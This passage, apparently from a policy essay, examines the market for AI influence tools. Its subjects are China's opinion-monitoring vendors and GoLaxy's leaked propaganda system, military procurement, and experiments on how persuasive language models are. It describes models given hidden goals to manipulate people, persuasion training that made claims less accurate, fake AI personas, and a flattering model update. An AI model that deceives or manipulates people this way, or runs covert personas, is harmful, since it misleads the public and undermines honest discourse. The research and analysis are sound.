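This market existed before the 2016 directive enlarged it. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* analyses about 3,100 government procurement notices for monitoring and controlling public opinion, the earliest from January 2007. The directive made the demand broad and permanent, so a company could develop a product with its own money, knowing that thousands of offices would need something like it every year. This is close to the guaranteed market that Belenzon and Cioaca describe, except that no single purchase had to be large.

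According to *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (2026), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, China's public-opinion industry is worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. No company dominates it. Ohlberg found that agencies often choose local vendors, many of which belong to or have ties with official media such as People's Daily and Xinhua. Those ties make it hard to separate public from private effort. A company owned by People's Daily may be seeking profit, but its research budget is not independent of the state the way an American software firm's usually is.

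### From monitoring to commenting

Officials who receive a warning can respond by having posts removed from Chinese platforms or by sending in commentators to change the subject and drown out critics. Party and government departments have employed such commentators for many years. The Communist Youth League alone has organised a network of 20 million part-time volunteers.

Vendors added software for managing these people. The "Army Dog" system, from the Beijing company Zhongke Dianji, lets an administrator assign tasks, hand out talking points, coordinate when and where comments appear, and track the results. A rival product from Beijing Wisdom Star mainly monitors staff, simplifies their tasks and evaluates their performance. The companies call these systems "smart", and some of them generate and distribute some text automatically, but Ohlberg concludes that they still rely heavily on human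 operators.

Probably no one but the state would have paid for these commenting systems. Businesses also organise favourable comments, but few have a large permanent staff of commentators who need daily instructions. State demand therefore seems to have created a new type of product, not just increased sales of an existing one. The product was technically simple. Until companies could add language models, the state was mainly buying a better way to organise its commentators' work.

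### Why the vendors moved abroad

Some of the overseas work extends domestic control. Chinese citizens and emigrants use Western platforms, and a scandal that begins there can spread back to China. Ohlberg reports that even small cities with little international contact increasingly want their suppliers to cover Western social media and control thousands of fake accounts. Leaders in Beijing also want to compete with the West for foreign opinion, and military and state security units run their own campaigns.

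ChinaTalk's *Selling China's Story* traces the growth of this business through hundreds of procurement announcements for overseas social media work between 2013 and 2020. The number of announcements rose sharply, and the buyers came from every province and level of government. Some agencies wanted a company to take over all their social media for a fixed period. That may be ordinary public relations if the accounts carry the agency's name, so the announcements cannot all count as evidence of covert influence.

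The domestic product does not work well abroad, because Chinese officials generally cannot order a foreign platform to delete a post and have few skilled staff who can write convincingly in foreign languages. Generative AI does not help them get posts deleted, but it helps a lot with the writing. Companies have since built language models such as DeepSeek's R1 into their products or used them as a basis for their own models.

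OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The users posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They also asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, which ChatGPT refused to write. Most of the posts investigators found had little or no visible engagement.

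The other report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the reports called "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The user's drafts included claims that 300 operators worked on these operations in a single province (in one draft) and that teams there had tried DeepSeek and Qwen models on their own computers (in another). OpenAI could not confirm the claim about the models, and officials have reason to exaggerate their work to superiors. If the staffing figure is right, the police were still using a lot of labour well after language models became cheap.

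### GoLaxy and its Smart Propaganda System

Ohlberg traces GoLaxy to a software research group set up in 1998 by the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences. GoLaxy's chairman, Cheng Xueqi, is also the institute's deputy director. The company has nearly 1,000 employees, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, and one of its investors is Sugon, a state-controlled supercomputer maker on a US export blacklist.

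In April 2025 a colleague sent Goldstein a link to 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents, nearly all in Mandarin. The source was apparently an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Most of the pages are undated, and the dated ones are mainly from 2020, 2022 and 2023, so much of the material is older than the DeepSeek model GoLaxy later said it had adopted.

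The documents describe a product called the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab, sets out its four functions. The system is supposed to:

1. follow political events across platforms, along with the opinions of major media and social media accounts;
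2. identify the people who matter most in a debate;
3. write and rewrite material in different styles for particular audiences;
4. publish, comment and repost through hundreds of automated accounts that staff control from one dashboard.

This would be fully automated influence, but the description comes from pitch materials that GoLaxy's team apparently prepared for senior leaders of the Academy of Sciences, whom it had good reason to impress. The company told them that GoPro had "already produced certain political effects", but gave no evidence that an outsider could check.

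GoLaxy also collected information on Americans, but accounts differ on how many members of Congress it covered. The New York Times reports that the company claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) gives the number as at least 117 sitting members. The Online Citizen says the system covered all members of the 117th Congress (2021–2023), which had more than 500 members. Somebody may have confused the number of the Congress with the number of members profiled.

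The New York Times adds that the company tracked more than 2,000 other American political and public figures, and 4,000 right-wing influencers and supporters of President Trump. The documents do not show how detailed the politicians' profiles were or what GoLaxy did with them. Profiles that listed personal weaknesses would be much more worrying than the voting records and biographies a lobbyist routinely keeps. Former US officials said they had seen no evidence that GoLaxy ran influence operations in the United States.

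Evidence of actual campaigns is stronger for Hong Kong and Taiwan. Around the time of the 2020 national security law, GoLaxy sorted through 180,000 Twitter accounts in Hong Kong and claimed to have found about 3,000 key participants and more than 100 opinion leaders. According to The New York Times, it then spread messages that played down public opposition to the law.

For Taiwan, the company built a database with 170 detailed profiles of politicians and entries on parties, religious groups and civic associations. Each party's entry recorded its attitude to China. In a weekly report from late 2023, staff tracked 634,448 pieces of online content about the coming presidential election, and in December the company recommended messages to exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters. It is unclear who, if anyone, sent those messages. Another project was to simulate the preferences and language of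 target audiences and create at least 100 virtual personas that could converse in Mandarin, Taiwanese Hokkien and English.

GoLaxy denies nearly all of this. It told The New York Times that it had built no bot network, had done no work related to Hong Kong or elections, and was an independent business with no government affiliation. It also said its products relied mainly on open-source data. That is hard to reconcile with the Taiwan database, which reportedly includes about 23 million household registration records from closed databases, roughly one for every person on the island. After reporters contacted GoLaxy, it removed references to its national security work from its website. Former US officials said American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's partnerships with Chinese intelligence and security agencies.

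People who accept the documents as real still disagree about how advanced the technology was. *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson's page for the archive at Vanderbilt, describes a company that "deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale". Ohlberg more cautiously reports that the fake accounts researchers have traced through the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns, and that fully autonomous systems were still largely in testing. Doublethink Lab confidently linked only four specific accounts to GoLaxy. The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether GoLaxy had ever used GoPro to generate and distribute propaganda automatically.

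GoLaxy's staff wrote that they had trouble creating fake personas on Facebook and other foreign platforms and were short of money and other resources, which supports the cautious reading. The shortage is surprising for a company with such well-placed clients. It may mean that the industry's steady income comes from domestic monitoring, and that companies struggle to get funds to develop anything more ambitious for use abroad.

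### What is known of military purchases

One of the leaked pages lists GoLaxy's clients, including a science and technology commission under China's top military body and Unit 61716 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), also known as Base 311. *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024) describes Base 311 as the only known operational PLA unit dedicated to influence work. Published accounts of the client list do not include prices or contracts, or specify what the unit bought. It could have been anything from a news-monitoring subscription to all of GoPro.

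Other vendors advertise similar connections. TRS, a listed company in Beijing, names the Ministry of State Security and several defence units among its customers. It also sells a commenting system, but Ohlberg could not establish that those customers use it. Anting, a company in north-eastern China, works on autonomous systems for intervening on social media, including X, with a university that has close defence ties.

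The best evidence of what the Chinese military wants comes from its public requests to suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the military published in 2023 and 2024. Most had nothing to do with persuasion. Of those that did, one was for a deepfake system with a searchable library of faces, voices and other material in at least ten languages. Another was for a language model that would analyse people's online footprints so that the military could influence them. A third was for a platform to simulate how a message spreads through social networks and changes opinion.

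Some of the equipment was for use inside China. One unit wanted portable deepfake systems for Tibet, and another wanted them to work alongside loudspeakers and drones that broadcast to the public.

Much of the list, including the simulated audiences, also appears in US Special Operations Command's 2025 request, and both record what was requested, not what was delivered. Most budgets were small and most deadlines were short, often three to six months, which suggests that the projects were experiments. According to McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, one military request was for a DeepSeek model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. They found that the PLA is adopting commercial language models for many purposes, and that commercial laboratories, not the government, build China's most capable models.

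Chinese military researchers wanted such a system long before those models existed. Li Bicheng, who spent his earlier career in PLA research institutes, was designing software to create and distribute deceptive content by 2016. In 2019 he and a researcher from Base 311 complained that the military's automated posts were mechanical, ignored the supposed author's age and job, and were easy to spot. Commercial language models could soon do much of what the two researchers wanted, but there is no public sign that the military's interest led to those models.

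Even so, little is known about what the PLA actually runs. Ohlberg notes that military and intelligence units, unlike hospitals or tax offices, typically do not publish details of their purchases. The 9,000 requests are an exception because the military wanted bids from companies that had not worked with it before. The requests exclude anything classified and have since gone offline. Probasco and colleagues chose not to cite individual documents because they are sensitive, so other researchers cannot easily check them.

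Watching the campaigns does not settle the matter either, because an outsider who finds a network of fake accounts can seldom tell which Chinese body is behind it. The PLA is one of several that probably take part, along with the propaganda department, the police and the Ministry of State Security. Taiwan blamed a branch of the PLA for social media interference in its 2018 elections but published no specific evidence. As of February 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga had found no direct evidence that the PLA was using generative AI for influence operations. The later requests show that the PLA is interested in doing so, but they are not direct evidence that it has.

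His testimony gives some support to the argument that each side's efforts prompt the other's. Chinese military writers often retell press reports of American influence operations and use the American threat to justify Chinese efforts. In 2022 two of them called for using social media bots to counter Western "smears". This is better evidence of a loop than the resemblance between two wish lists. But an author who wants funding for bots would probably mention the Americans anyway, and the party's fear of its own public is older than any of these articles.

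### A civilian market with military customers

The Chinese case does not fit neatly into an argument about military procurement, because the industry's regular customers were propaganda offices, police bureaus, hospitals and courts that wanted to avoid trouble with the local public. Vendors later took products from this civilian government market to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, the reverse of the direction in Briant's account of SCL. A limit on what armies may buy would not have affected most of the industry's income.

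This is good evidence that a state can make an influence industry grow faster by giving officials a lasting reason to buy. It is weaker evidence that the state sped up the underlying technology, because the large improvement in what vendors could offer came when they connected their systems to general language models.

The state also influenced the design of the products, not always to its own advantage. Ohlberg points out that the vendors designed their tools around domestic priorities, which may make them less effective abroad. A system that helps thousands of employees repeat an approved message is useful on a platform where censors remove the replies, but on a foreign platform the replies stay up, and readers may notice that everyone is saying the same thing.

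### Russia and Israel

Russia's Meliorator software had a state client but was closer to an in-house project than a commercial product. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that a deputy editor-in-chief at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had organised its development. The software created and ran fake accounts on X in bulk. An officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, later set up a private organisation that used the accounts, with the Kremlin's approval and financial support. Investigators identified 968 accounts. The announcement gave no price, and there may never have been one, since RT's own staff did the work. Other Russian operators rely on commercial AI. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network, that had been used to write batches of comments for X and Telegram accounts with no open connection to Rybar.

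The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had allocated about $2 million to an online campaign and hired Stoic, a political marketing company in Tel Aviv, to run it. Hundreds of fake accounts posed as Americans and posted pro-Israel comments, many of them aimed at Black Democratic members of Congress. Stoic used ChatGPT to write many of the posts and also set up three fake news sites. The ministry denied any involvement.

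The reported budget was somewhat less than US Central Command paid for its persona software in 2010, when people still had to do the writing. By late 2023 a marketing company could use a commercial chatbot for much of the writing, so the Israeli funding probably did little to advance the technology.

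## Whether persuasive power comes from commercial AI or from purpose-built work

Stoic, the Israeli ministry's contractor, wrote many of its posts with a publicly available chatbot. How much a military budget can add to a chatbot's persuasive power depends on whether special training would make the model much more persuasive. Researchers have tested this by having models argue with tens of thousands of people, varying the model, its training and its instructions.

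### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. The researchers recruited 76,977 UK adults and had 19 language models try to persuade them on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, so an effect of 10 points means that persuaded participants ended up, on average, 10 points closer to the model's position than the control group did.

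A developer builds a chatbot by training a model on a huge amount of text, then training it further to shape how it behaves in conversation. The table shows how much each change added to the model's persuasive effect.

| Change | Compared with | Extra effect (points) | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | The trend across all models | 1.59 | A few large companies |
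| The developer's newer round of later training | An older GPT-4o of the same size | 3.50 | The developer |
| Persuasion training, open models | The same models without it | 2.32 | Anyone with enough recorded conversations |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | The same models without it | 0.63 | Anyone with enough recorded conversations |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | An instruction to be as persuasive as possible | 2.29 | Any user |
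| Personalisation | The same models without personal details | 0.43 | Anyone with personal data |

Size had the clearest effect among open models, which anyone can download and modify, because the researchers could give them all the same later training. The researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion among commercial models, whose developers train them in different and secret ways. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a smaller experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI in which more capable models were better at persuading people. The two results are compatible because capability depends on training as well as size.

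The biggest difference in the table is between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025. It is larger than the gain Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a model with 100 times the computing power of the largest ones they tested. They could not see what OpenAI had changed. The company may have made the model more likely to supply information, with no political aim. Even if later training matters more than size, specialist buyers do not necessarily have the advantage, because the most effective later training in the study was done by a commercial company.

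The researchers also tried two ways of training models specifically to persuade. In the first, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, which made no significant difference. In the second, they trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. This worked much better, and according to an earlier version of the paper, it raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter.

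Personalisation never added more than one point, whichever method the researchers used. They gave the models a person's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine facts such as age and party. This is a poor result for anyone who expects audience data to be the main source of persuasive power, including the firms that sell such data to armed forces. But a 2024 study, cited in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), found that messages tailored to a psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. Yayboke's case for specialised tools also depends on finding the right sources and moment, which the 2025 experiments did not test.

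### Why accuracy fell

The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and other techniques from the psychology of persuasion were less effective than plain facts and evidence, and some were less effective than giving the model no particular technique.

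When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but many of the extra claims were wrong, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The newer GPT-4o's claims were also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older version's. Persuasion training on the open models lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

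The false claims seem to have been a by-product of producing more claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, false claims were not linked with persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes presumably runs out of accurate ones. The training did nothing to prevent this, because the system chose replies by how far they would change a person's mind, and a false claim could do that as well as a true one.

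A buyer could also train for accuracy, though the model would probably make fewer claims. An army that worries about its credibility might want this, but a covert operator who expects to abandon an account next month has less reason to pay for it. The researchers estimate that using every lever together would produce an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30 per cent of the claims would be inaccurate.

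### Commercial models against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared commercial models with people who are good at persuasion, in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google and had no special persuasion training. In the three experiments on political attitudes, the researchers instructed the models to argue with facts and evidence. They did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

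The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, helped to choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their conversations moved people by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than the AI models' conversations did. The AI models beat randomly chosen online workers by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and professional fundraisers by 5.9. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters' effect rose to 9.7 points, still 4.1 points behind the AI, and the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

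In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control group, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026 the researchers questioned participants from the three attitude experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, statistically indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to give. A propagandist who wanted a lasting change would probably have to repeat the conversations, and the researchers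 do not know whether that would work. The decline matters less to a propagandist who needs only one action soon, such as a vote next week.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the volume of information it gave. The models wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in two of the experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. The share of false claims had almost no bearing on whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

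This matters for covert work because a false persona has to pass for a person, and people do not write 300 words in a second. An operator who keeps to human speed gives up much of the AI's advantage. Each persona would still argue about as well as a coached debating champion, and the operator could run thousands at once. The gain would then come mainly from cheaper labour, which is also how RAND described the value of generative AI to staff who work on influence.

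These results come from paid volunteers who stayed for a median of 14 minutes. Few people will discuss policy with a stranger online for that long. Views of candidates may also be harder to shift than views of policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), four chatbots shifted views on immigration by 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for a human advocate, but the advocate appeared in a video of a minute or less and could not answer questions. Part of the chatbots' lead may be due to the format, since in the 2025 experiments a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a short message it had written.

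### What a determined buyer could add

A commercial model with a few lines of instruction already out-argues champion debaters, so most of the persuasive power in these experiments came from commercial development. Special training helped weaker models most, so it is most useful as a way to catch up for buyers who cannot or will not use the best commercial services, such as a unit that needs software on a stand-alone laptop or an agency whose requests AI companies would refuse.

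Training a system this way would not cost much by military standards. At £12 an hour, roughly what the researchers paid participants in 2026, the 56,283 conversations behind the 2025 persuasion training would cost about £100,000 in pay. That is a small fraction of the price of Central Command's persona software in 2010, and a political consultancy or a wealthy activist could also afford it. A state would therefore have no special advantage unless it collected far more conversations or found a better method. A better method may be possible, since the researchers think their system would have gained more if it could have chosen between persuasive strategies as well as between replies.

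Many of the researchers in both projects belong to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They had to build a persuasion-trained system to find out how dangerous one would be, and they published the method. The institute does not allow them to share most transcripts from the 2026 experiments, partly because transcripts labelled with how much each person was persuaded could be used to train more persuasive models. Khlaaf raised the same difficulty about military tools, but here it arises in research meant to be protective.

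Another way to specialise is to build around a commercial model without retraining it. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes teams of AI agents with access to more than three million pieces of evidence from school and college debates. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and the system won 85 per cent of 20 simulated rounds against human-written cases. However, another AI model judged the rounds, and the only human evidence is five coaches' ratings of a handful of arguments, so "superpersuasive" is much too strong a word. The experiment does show that a small team can add organisation and evidence to a commercial model for little money, and many military contractors would probably do something similar.

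Manipulative techniques seem to add little to a model's power to change political opinions. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal. In one version they also instructed it to use techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. On public policy, the instruction raised the share of replies with a manipulative element from 8.8 to 30.3 per cent but did not make the model significantly more persuasive. It did help on some measures in the financial and health studies. A buyer who wants to change political opinions would apparently do better to ask for more facts.

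### What advertisers and platforms pay for

Commercial buyers pay for changes in behavior rather than changes of opinion as such. Advertisers want a response they can count, such as a click, a sign-up or a sale. Social media platforms want people to stay longer so they can show them more advertisements. Chatbot companies want users to come back and subscribe.

Training a model to please users can make it less persuasive. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered people excessively, saying it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. A model that tells users they are right may keep them talking, but it will not persuade them of a view they dislike. Flattery could still entrench what people already believe, which would suit a state that wanted to deepen existing divisions rather than change minds.

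Advertising is already largely automated. On the big platforms, software runs the auction for each advertising slot, chooses who sees the advertisement and adjusts the campaign as responses come in. Generative AI now produces much of the text and imagery. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta aimed to let businesses supply a product image and a budget and have AI do the rest by the end of 2026. Such a system would automate influence from start to finish, on a scale no military has publicly attempted.

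Field evidence on how well targeted advertising persuades people is weaker than the industry's size might suggest. The personality-matched advertisements that DARPA's Kettler cited ran on Facebook. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that Facebook's software had decided who saw each version. The groups may therefore have differed in ways unrelated to the personality matching.

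Sales are also a noisier measure than they look. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, examined 25 large field experiments with American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. In the typical experiment, the range of plausible returns on ad spending was more than 100 percentage points wide, so advertisers often could not tell a very profitable campaign from one that lost money. In politics, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on campaign advertisements and found small effects regardless of the message or audience.

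Chatbots may change this. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro as evidence that chatbots can persuade people to make purchases. If chatbots sell more than banner ads, retailers will have a strong reason to collect the kind of data that the 2025 researchers had to pay for, thousands of conversations labelled by whether the person was persuaded. Retailers would get this data free with every sale, and far more of it than an army could gather by experiment. A model trained on it might be better at selling shoes than at changing opinions about a military base, but skills such as answering objections would probably carry over.

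### Where a state wants something else

States and advertisers both want fluent messages in many languages, forecasts of how an audience will respond, and quick tests of one version against another. A military buyer can expect all of these to improve without paying for the research, because commercial demand is so large.

The 2026 experiments hid from participants whether their partner was human. Hackenburg and colleagues mention other research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so concealing the use of AI may add little persuasive power. Concealing the sponsor, as the US military did in its vaccine campaign in the Philippines, could matter much more. None of these experiments named a foreign government as the source, so they don't show how much a state gains by hiding its role. Honest retailers have little reason to test this, because they don't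 need to hide who they are.

Suppression, another item on US Special Operations Command's wish list, keeps the other side's arguments out of sight, so it is not really a form of persuasion. It could still matter a good deal, because people in the experiments heard only one side, whereas people in a public argument usually hear both. Few advertisers would take the legal risk of using suppression.

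A state might also buy reach. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. An advertiser can pay a platform for exposure, but a covert operator may need false accounts, local partners or a fake news site, and much of the known government money for influence software has gone toward getting exposure in these ways. States pay for access and secrecy and get the arguments from commercial models, which supports the view that they steer the technology.

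### How AI companies test for manipulation

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. They disagree about whether to include persuasion. The framework OpenAI adopted in 2023 rated a model "high" risk if its content was as persuasive as a figure with nationwide influence, such as a political campaign manager. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 and said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. As of 2025, Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks also set no persuasion threshold.

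Google moved in the opposite direction that September, when it announced a threshold for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm as a result. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends protecting models that reach it from theft by insiders and well-resourced criminals, but not with the stronger measures it wants for models that could speed up AI research. It reasons that manipulation does harm more slowly and that society can defend itself.

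The framework also lets Google consider what rival models can do. If a competitor's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may judge that releasing its own adds little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every company reasoned this way, all their models could become more persuasive without any one release seeming to add much risk.

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the threshold. Google recruited 610 people in the UK, had some talk to a model that was trying to persuade them, and showed the rest flashcards with arguments on the same topic. It then measured changes in their opinions and their willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures but was not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the model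 was well below the threshold. The report does not give the result that would have triggered an alert, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came.

Results also vary by country. When Akbulut and colleagues ran the larger version of this test, results in India differed significantly from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A model that passes a test on British volunteers could be more or less persuasive with the audiences that foreign influence campaigns usually target.

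xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the dual-use abilities it assesses, next to cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Grok 4.20 was also among the models in the experiments against human experts, so there is an outside measure of its persuasiveness to set beside the company's own.

A model that is able to persuade may still refuse to do so. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would argue for harmful positions on topics such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Such refusals would stop few military campaigns, because most of what an influence unit needs to write, such as a post that questions a vaccine or praises a government, looks like ordinary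 political argument. A model cannot determine from the text alone whether a student or an army will publish it, or under whose name.

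## Whether government money adds to private effort

Commercial models already argue well, so a government gains little by paying for the same ability. A contract could still lead a company to do work it would otherwise have skipped or delayed. No study has measured this effect for persuasion software, but economists have measured it for facial recognition, military research and small technology companies. Their results give some idea of when government money adds to private effort.

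### Contracts that come with data

Chinese police forces hire companies to recognise faces in street video. These companies can train their software on the video, then apply what they learn to products for shops. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested whether access to the video leads companies to produce more commercial software.

They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and looked for them in nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They then compared firms whose first government contract came from the police. Some worked in places with many high-resolution cameras per resident, so their contracts probably gave them a lot of data. Others worked in places with few cameras. Both groups gained the money and prestige of a police contract, so a difference between them is more likely due to the data.

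Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial programs than firms with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20.2 per cent on their pre-contract output. They also released about 2.9 more programs for government, an increase of 51.9 per cent, so police work did not crowd out commercial work. Commercial output also rose after data-scarce contracts, by about 5.8 programs, so the extra data accounts for only about a quarter of the total commercial increase among firms with data-rich contracts.

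The main weakness is that the contracts were not randomly assigned. Firms that won data-rich contracts were older and had more capital on average. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that these firms had already been growing faster, and the result held when they left out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai. But they inferred each firm's access to data from the number of cameras, and they counted programs without measuring their quality.

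In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked at why the police bought the software. They matched reports of local unrest with police purchases and found that when unrest rose by one standard deviation, facial-recognition contracts rose by about 0.2 standard deviations the next quarter. A troubled local economy might have caused both, so they also estimated the effect using only unrest they could predict from the weather. That estimate was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

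Firms that won police contracts after unrest released about ten more programs over the next two years, roughly half of them commercial. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts showed no sign of losing out.

The political motive is an inference from timing, since no document in the study gives the police's reasons. Some of the increase may also reflect which firms won contracts and how large those contracts were. Police contractors released 9.8 more programs than firms that won other government contracts in the same places. Adjusting for company size and contract value reduced the gap to 4.0, which was no longer statistically significant. A version of the estimate based on the weather gave 4.1, which was significant.

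This is the closest parallel to China's opinion-monitoring market, where officials also buy software because they fear the public. It suggests that officials' fear of unrest can lead to the steady development of new products, including some for private customers. Whether persuasion software would follow the same pattern depends largely on how useful the government's data is.

### Research money and company budgets

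Most influence contracts don't give firms video from an entire city. More broadly, government research funding may lead firms to spend more of their own money on research, or it may just pay for work they had already planned.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led, on average, to a 5 to 6 per cent increase in privately funded research. They studied industries across the wealthy countries of the OECD and individual firms in France. Governments may direct money to industries that are already doing well, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so the researchers used changes in defence research budgets, which tend to follow wars and politics more than the prospects of any one industry.

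The method depends on the assumption that defence budgets affect private research only through government research money. This assumption can fail during a military build-up if firms also expect larger orders for finished equipment, because some of their research spending is then a response to those expected orders. The increase that Belenzon and Cioaca estimated also depends on firms expecting such orders.

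The percentages also make little sense where the government is a tiny part of the market. If the average applied to advertising software, raising the budget of DARPA's INCAS programme by a tenth, or $1.5 million a year, would lead Meta alone to spend at least $1.2 billion more on research. The estimate is more plausible for aerospace, where governments pay for a large share of the research.

### How narrowly the buyer defines the product

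The way a government asks for a product also affects what firms do with the money. From 2018, the US Air Force ran two kinds of competition for small research awards at the same time. In conventional competitions, officials described the technology they wanted, such as a coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In open ones, firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need.

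*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly lost. Three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available budget set the cutoff, so firms just above and just below it should have been similar. The main sample was 2,283 firms that had not previously won such an award.

Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of getting a later defence contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, of attracting venture capital by about 12 points, and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these, although they were worth about $150,000, compared with $50,000 for open awards. There was weaker evidence that conventional awards helped firms win more awards of the same kind, which suggests that some companies learn to support themselves with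 small government research contracts.

Winning an open award increased later defence contracts and original patents even among firms that had previously applied to the conventional competition. This suggests that the open competition did not get better results simply by attracting better start-ups. The main weaknesses are that the estimates are imprecise and that they measure the success of individual firms. If an investor backs a winner instead of its competitor, the winner does better but total research may not increase.

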